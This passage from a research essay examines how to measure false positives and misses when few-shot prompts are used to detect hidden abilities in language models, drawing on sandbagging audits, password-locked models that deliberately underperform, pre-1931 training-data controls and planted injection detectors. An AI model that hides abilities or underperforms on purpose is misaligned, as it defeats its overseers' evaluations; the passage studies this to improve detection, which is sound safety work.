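A locked model cannot serve as a known-absent control, because it still has the ability when the password is missing. The weaker model it imitates is also a poor control, because it may have some of the ability. It is also usually smaller, so it may learn less from demonstrations, which would make the false-positive rate look too low.

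Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind test with both locked and unlocked models. One team built the models, and another tried to identify which ones were hiding an ability. The second team tried few-shot prompts and 16 other prompts, looking for unusually large improvements. One locked model gained less from prompting than an ordinary Llama model did. Some prompts unrelated to the task helped the unlocked models at least as much as the locked ones. When the team could also fine-tune the models, training on one correct solution raised two unlocked models' scores by about 10 percentage points on some questions.

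These were false positives in a search for deliberately hidden abilities, but they may not have been false positives for latent mechanisms, since an ordinary model can also do better than it does by default. They show that the size of an improvement is a poor guide to its cause. Comparing every model with a single reference model also misled the team, because different unlocked models responded to different prompts.

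Calibrating the test requires many models known to lack the mechanism. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models were too few to estimate error rates. If three out of five models without the mechanism pass a test, the estimated false-positive rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 40 such models and the same pass rate, the standard error would be about 8 points.

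### Python for a model from 1930

A more natural way to ensure that a model lacks an ability is to leave out the training data that would teach it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained language models on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers or programming languages. For comparison, they trained models of the same architecture on modern web text, which includes code. They showed both kinds of model randomly chosen Python functions as demonstrations and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

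The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, but they solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly with training compute. All their correct programs were either very simple, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. One model wrote a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the prompt's encoding function, which shifted each letter of a message five places.

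This is the closest thing so far to a false-positive measurement for a few-shot test. A researcher who counted any correct program as evidence that a model already knew Python would be wrong about these models. The successes also suggest that such a test should leave out questions whose answer is a small edit of a demonstration. Although the model had no prior knowledge of Python, it may still have drawn on latent knowledge to write the decoding function, because old books discuss ciphers and inverse operations.

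The control is imperfect. Some later text slipped into the training data, and the 13-billion-weight model has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Machine transcription of old books also left many errors, which make training less efficient. The modern model did better even on questions that didn't depend on later knowledge, so the missing code may not explain the whole gap in programming. Other researchers can test this pair, since talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* provides a modern model with the same architecture and training compute.

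### Behaviours a model holds and tables it doesn't

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares behaviours that a model can already produce with information it can't have. The behaviours include answering in French or like a pirate, and simple operations such as returning the last word of the input. The information consists of two arbitrary mappings. One assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model has to give the word for the first letter of its input.

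In one study, researchers trained one vector for each layer and added that same vector to the layer's activations for every input. Any difference between the answers to two inputs must then come from the original model. In four small models, training the vectors on eight examples produced 59% of the gain from training on 80 for styles like French, and 68% for the simple operations. The researchers measured these gains on new inputs, so the vectors had not just stored the training examples.

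The table gave a very different result. Eight examples covered eight of the 26 letters. The models gave the right word for 28% of new inputs that began with one of those letters, and for 0.1% of inputs that began with any other letter. Gröger and colleagues conclude that training brought out the behaviours but had to store the table entries, which seems clearly right for these tasks.

The vectors could store about 200 entries of a larger table, so only the result on unseen letters separates the two cases. However, an arbitrary table, like the random word labels used to test probes, can only be memorised. A new rule that extends to new inputs, such as adding an extra one to every sum, could pass the same check. The table therefore measures how often memorisation produces a false positive, but not how often in-context rule learning does.

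Gröger and colleagues also put four demonstrations in the prompt instead of training the model. These are the average gains across 18 models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Four demonstrations in the prompt | Fine-tuning on 160 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Styles such as French | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Simple operations | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Arbitrary mappings | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The demonstrations brought out behaviours the models had and almost nothing they lacked. This is encouraging for few-shot testing, but the low false-positive rate may not apply to a stronger model. The prompts for the mappings contained the whole table as well as the four examples, so the models had the information in front of them and failed to use it. A more capable model could look up the answer, and the same test would then have a high false-positive rate.

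Some of the apparent misses came from the scoring. The average gain for answering like a pirate was only 0.11, because the score measured how closely the words matched a set of target answers. Gröger and colleagues read the answers of ten models, and for nine of them, between 36% and 99% of the answers contained pirate language.

A separate experiment gives a better idea of how often demonstrations miss a behaviour. It tested 100 behaviours, such as answering in Thai script or only in questions, at different stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B. Two demonstrations brought out 91 of them after supervised fine-tuning, but only 82 in the final model, after preference training. Fine-tuning the final model still produced 90 or 91 of them. The final model had probably kept the other behaviours but become less likely to continue a bare series of examples.

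Fine-tuning results can't replace few-shot ones. The average change that demonstrations made to the activations was almost at right angles to the change that fine-tuning added, and keeping only that average preserved less of the gain. Gröger and colleagues conclude that demonstrations produce similar behaviours in a different way.

### A matched pair for the injection test

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) planted a mechanism for detecting injections by fine-tuning seven post-trained models to report injected concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5% on concepts it was not trained on, with no false alarms.

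The few-shot test could be run on such a model before and after training, but the original model may already have the mechanism and have failed only because it needed a better prompt. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a somewhat better candidate for a model that lacks the mechanism, Llama-3.1-8B. Injections made this model more likely to say yes when asked about an injected thought, but they had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The average difference in log-odds was −0.006, indistinguishable from zero. This test, too, used no demonstrations.

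Training can also damage the model's other abilities. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and a model in that state might fail a few-shot test because it can no longer follow examples. Applying only 70% of the weight change kept detection at 77% and raised the maths score to 66.5%. The planted detector also responded almost only to vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those from training, whereas a natural mechanism might respond to anything unusual.

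An arbitrary rule would solve the problem of the unknown original. The researcher picks two random directions, u and w, at right angles to each other in a base model's activations. The researcher then trains one copy of the model to answer yes after an injection of u and no after an injection of −u, and trains another copy the same way with w in place of u. Both copies learn to do this only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to answer as the base model would.

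The researcher then gives both copies six demonstrations of one rule, without the password, and tests them on new trials:

| Rule in the demonstrations | Copy trained on u | Copy trained on w |
|---|---|---|
| Yes after u, no after −u | Has the mechanism, so a failure is a miss | Lacks it, so a pass is a false positive |
| Yes after w, no after −w | Lacks it, so a pass is a false positive | Has the mechanism, so a failure is a miss |

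Each copy has the mechanism for one rule but not the other, and both have had the same amount of training, with similar side effects. Ordinary training should link a random direction to the word "yes" only by chance, and choosing the signs at random would balance out such links over many pairs. Adding the password afterwards confirms that the planted rule is still there.

Forty pairs, each with new directions, would give usable estimates. Knowing one rule may make it harder to learn the other from the demonstrations, so some copies should get the same training with shuffled answers, which leaves them with neither rule. The researcher could run the format-only control and the diagnostic questions on the same copies to see which best separates the two groups. Half the pairs should be used to choose the pass mark and the other half to measure the error rates.

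The method of planting should vary too. Only some locks should have demonstrations in their training prompts, and the rules should vary in strength. In an experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later by fine-tuning. If the test's few-shot error rates varied that much between planting methods, a single overall error rate would be of little use.

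Even a well-planted rule may be easier to elicit than an ability that arose in ordinary training. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models specifically to perform well on the hidden task, which may have made the good answers easier to elicit. The miss rate for natural abilities is therefore probably higher than the one measured on planted rules.
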